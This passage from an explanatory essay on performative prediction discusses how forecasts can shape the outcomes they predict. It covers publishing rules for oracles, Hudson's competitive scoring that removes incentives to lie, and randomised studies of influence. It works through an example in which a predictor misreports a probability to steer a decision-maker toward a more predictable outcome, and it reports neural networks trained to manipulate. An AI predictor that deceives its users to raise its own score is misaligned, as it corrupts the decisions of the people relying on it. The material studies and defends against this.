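Any remedy that works through the objective faces a dilemma. An influence-blind learner ignores a bonus for desirable outcomes, so the developer must build a learner that chooses its output for its effect on people, and its safety depends on whether the developer chose the right goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says that rewarding a predictor for desirable outcomes is essentially building an agent. Rubi and Johannes make the same objection to asking an oracle for the fixed point that is better for humanity, because one reason to use an oracle was to avoid specifying such goals.

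Bengio and colleagues try to limit the problem by having a program separate from the predictor decide which answer to publish. The predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible answer, treating the answer as an intervention. If several answers would come true once published, the program chooses among them using written criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted probability of harm.

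The program can also withhold an answer that would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answer. If the bank has a 5% chance of a run without a forecast, publishing the accurate 90% forecast raises the log-odds by about 5.1, and publishing the accurate 10% forecast raises them by about 0.7. A limit of 1 would block the 90% forecast and allow the 10% one. If the bank was already failing, with a 95% chance of a run, the program could publish the 90% forecast because that would slightly lower the risk.

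A publishing rule seems better than rewarding the predictor for outcomes. The program can't gain by publishing a false probability, and people can inspect its rule. But the rule depends on a judgment about which outcomes are harmful, and it works only if the predictor correctly estimates what would happen both with and without the answer. Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the proof concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. A bank run caused by an accurate forecast requires no such errors, so preventing it depends on the publishing rule.

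### Competition between predictors

Hudson instead proposes that a decision-maker ask for a separate forecast for each available action, then take the action whose forecast they like best. This lets a person choose the outcome. It also removes the predictor's incentive to interfere if the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision, because a forecast that already assumes a particular action then cannot change its own outcome.

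When a decision-maker chooses between actions using a single predictor's forecasts, the predictor has a new reason to lie. Suppose one project has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. The predictor is scored only on the project that goes ahead, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it forecasts both projects honestly, the decision-maker picks the better one, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it instead claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, while honestly giving the worse one 25%, the decision-maker picks the worse one. The predictor's expected score is then −0.56, which is higher because that project's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm had earlier proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

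Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and give each one its own raw score minus the average raw score of the others. Choosing the more predictable project would raise every predictor's raw score equally, so none gains from it. In the example, suppose the decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each project. If one predictor gives a false forecast for the better project and the other gives a true one, the better project goes ahead and the first predictor loses about 0.22 to the second. If both give false forecasts, the worse project goes ahead and both get zero, but either could gain about 0.22 by switching to a true forecast.

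Hudson proved that under this rule, every predictor being honest is always an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor gains by being the only one to change its forecasts. Other equilibria can exist, but in all of them the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proved that no other symmetric scoring rule achieves this, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasts for the actions not taken may still be somewhat inaccurate. A decision-maker who needs those forecasts to be accurate too can sometimes choose at random among the actions they find acceptable.

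Hudson trained neural networks in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately rewarding them for influencing the decision. Without competition, a network became more accurate about the action the decision-maker took, but its average accuracy over all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the quality of the decisions kept improving.

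In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network removed more of this behaviour, and did so faster, than taking away the reward for influence.

The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, although slight differences between predictions did not lead to dishonesty in the experiments. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. For example, someone choosing a restaurant from forecasts of how much they will enjoy each one may still order a different dish because of the forecast. Hudson showed that a decision-maker can search a long list efficiently by repeatedly comparing one half with the other.

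The method works better for a hospital than for a newspaper. The intensive-care unit in Hudson's earlier example would get honest forecasts of what would happen with and without extra care, and could then provide the care. A newspaper has thousands of readers who each decide separately whether to withdraw their money, so nobody can choose the outcome for all of them. Competition gives predictors a reason to report what they know, but it does not give them knowledge they lack, such as how well radiotherapy would work for patients who no longer receive it.

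### Measuring influence

Randomisation can supply some of that knowledge. A school could withhold its exam forecasts from a randomly chosen holdout group of pupils. In the earlier example, pupils with a forecast of 40% pass 40% of the time, so the forecasts look perfectly accurate in the school's records. If similar pupils who get no forecast pass 50% of the time, comparing the two groups will reveal the harm. With about 380 pupils in each group, a standard test would detect a difference this large about 80% of the time.

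The erasures in a counterfactual oracle allow the same comparison between outcomes with and without a forecast. In the experiment with 26 companies, profit was 6 without a forecast and 7.8 with one, and the difference directly measures the oracle's influence.

Small changes to a forecast are less disruptive than withholding it, but they can fail to reveal a better fixed point. A newspaper that has settled on a 90% chance of a run could publish forecasts a few points higher or lower for similar banks. It would find that the response map has a slope of about 0.64 there, and a straight line with that slope crosses the diagonal only at 90%. Nothing in the results would suggest that a forecast of 10% would also have come true. To discover that, the newspaper would have to publish a very different forecast, which could be badly wrong and cause harm.

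People outside a company can sometimes measure its influence without its cooperation. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly swapped results near the top of a search page, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or left the page unchanged before users saw it. Over five months, 85 participants produced about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

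| Change to the page on Google | Fall in clicks on the top result |
|---|---|
| Move it down one place | 44% (from 43% of clicks to 24%) |
| Move it down two places | 63% |
| Move it down one place and add advertisements and shopping boxes | 66% |

The last row covers only searches for which Google normally showed a shopping box, about 3% of the total. On Bing, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 53%, but there were too few searches for a precise estimate.

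These are large effects from small changes, though the researchers recruited the participants personally and measured clicks rather than harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that effects like these give a lower bound on a platform's power over its users, as long as one person's results don't affect what another does. That condition is reasonable for most searches but would fail for a bank run, where each depositor watches the others.

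In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, whichever result was at the top got the most clicks on average. They conclude that all these rankings were close to performatively stable. If a search engine learned only from clicks, its own data could therefore confirm almost any of them. But the result that Google normally puts first got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there. This suggests that Google's usual order was better than the alternatives, and the researchers could see this only because they had randomized the order.
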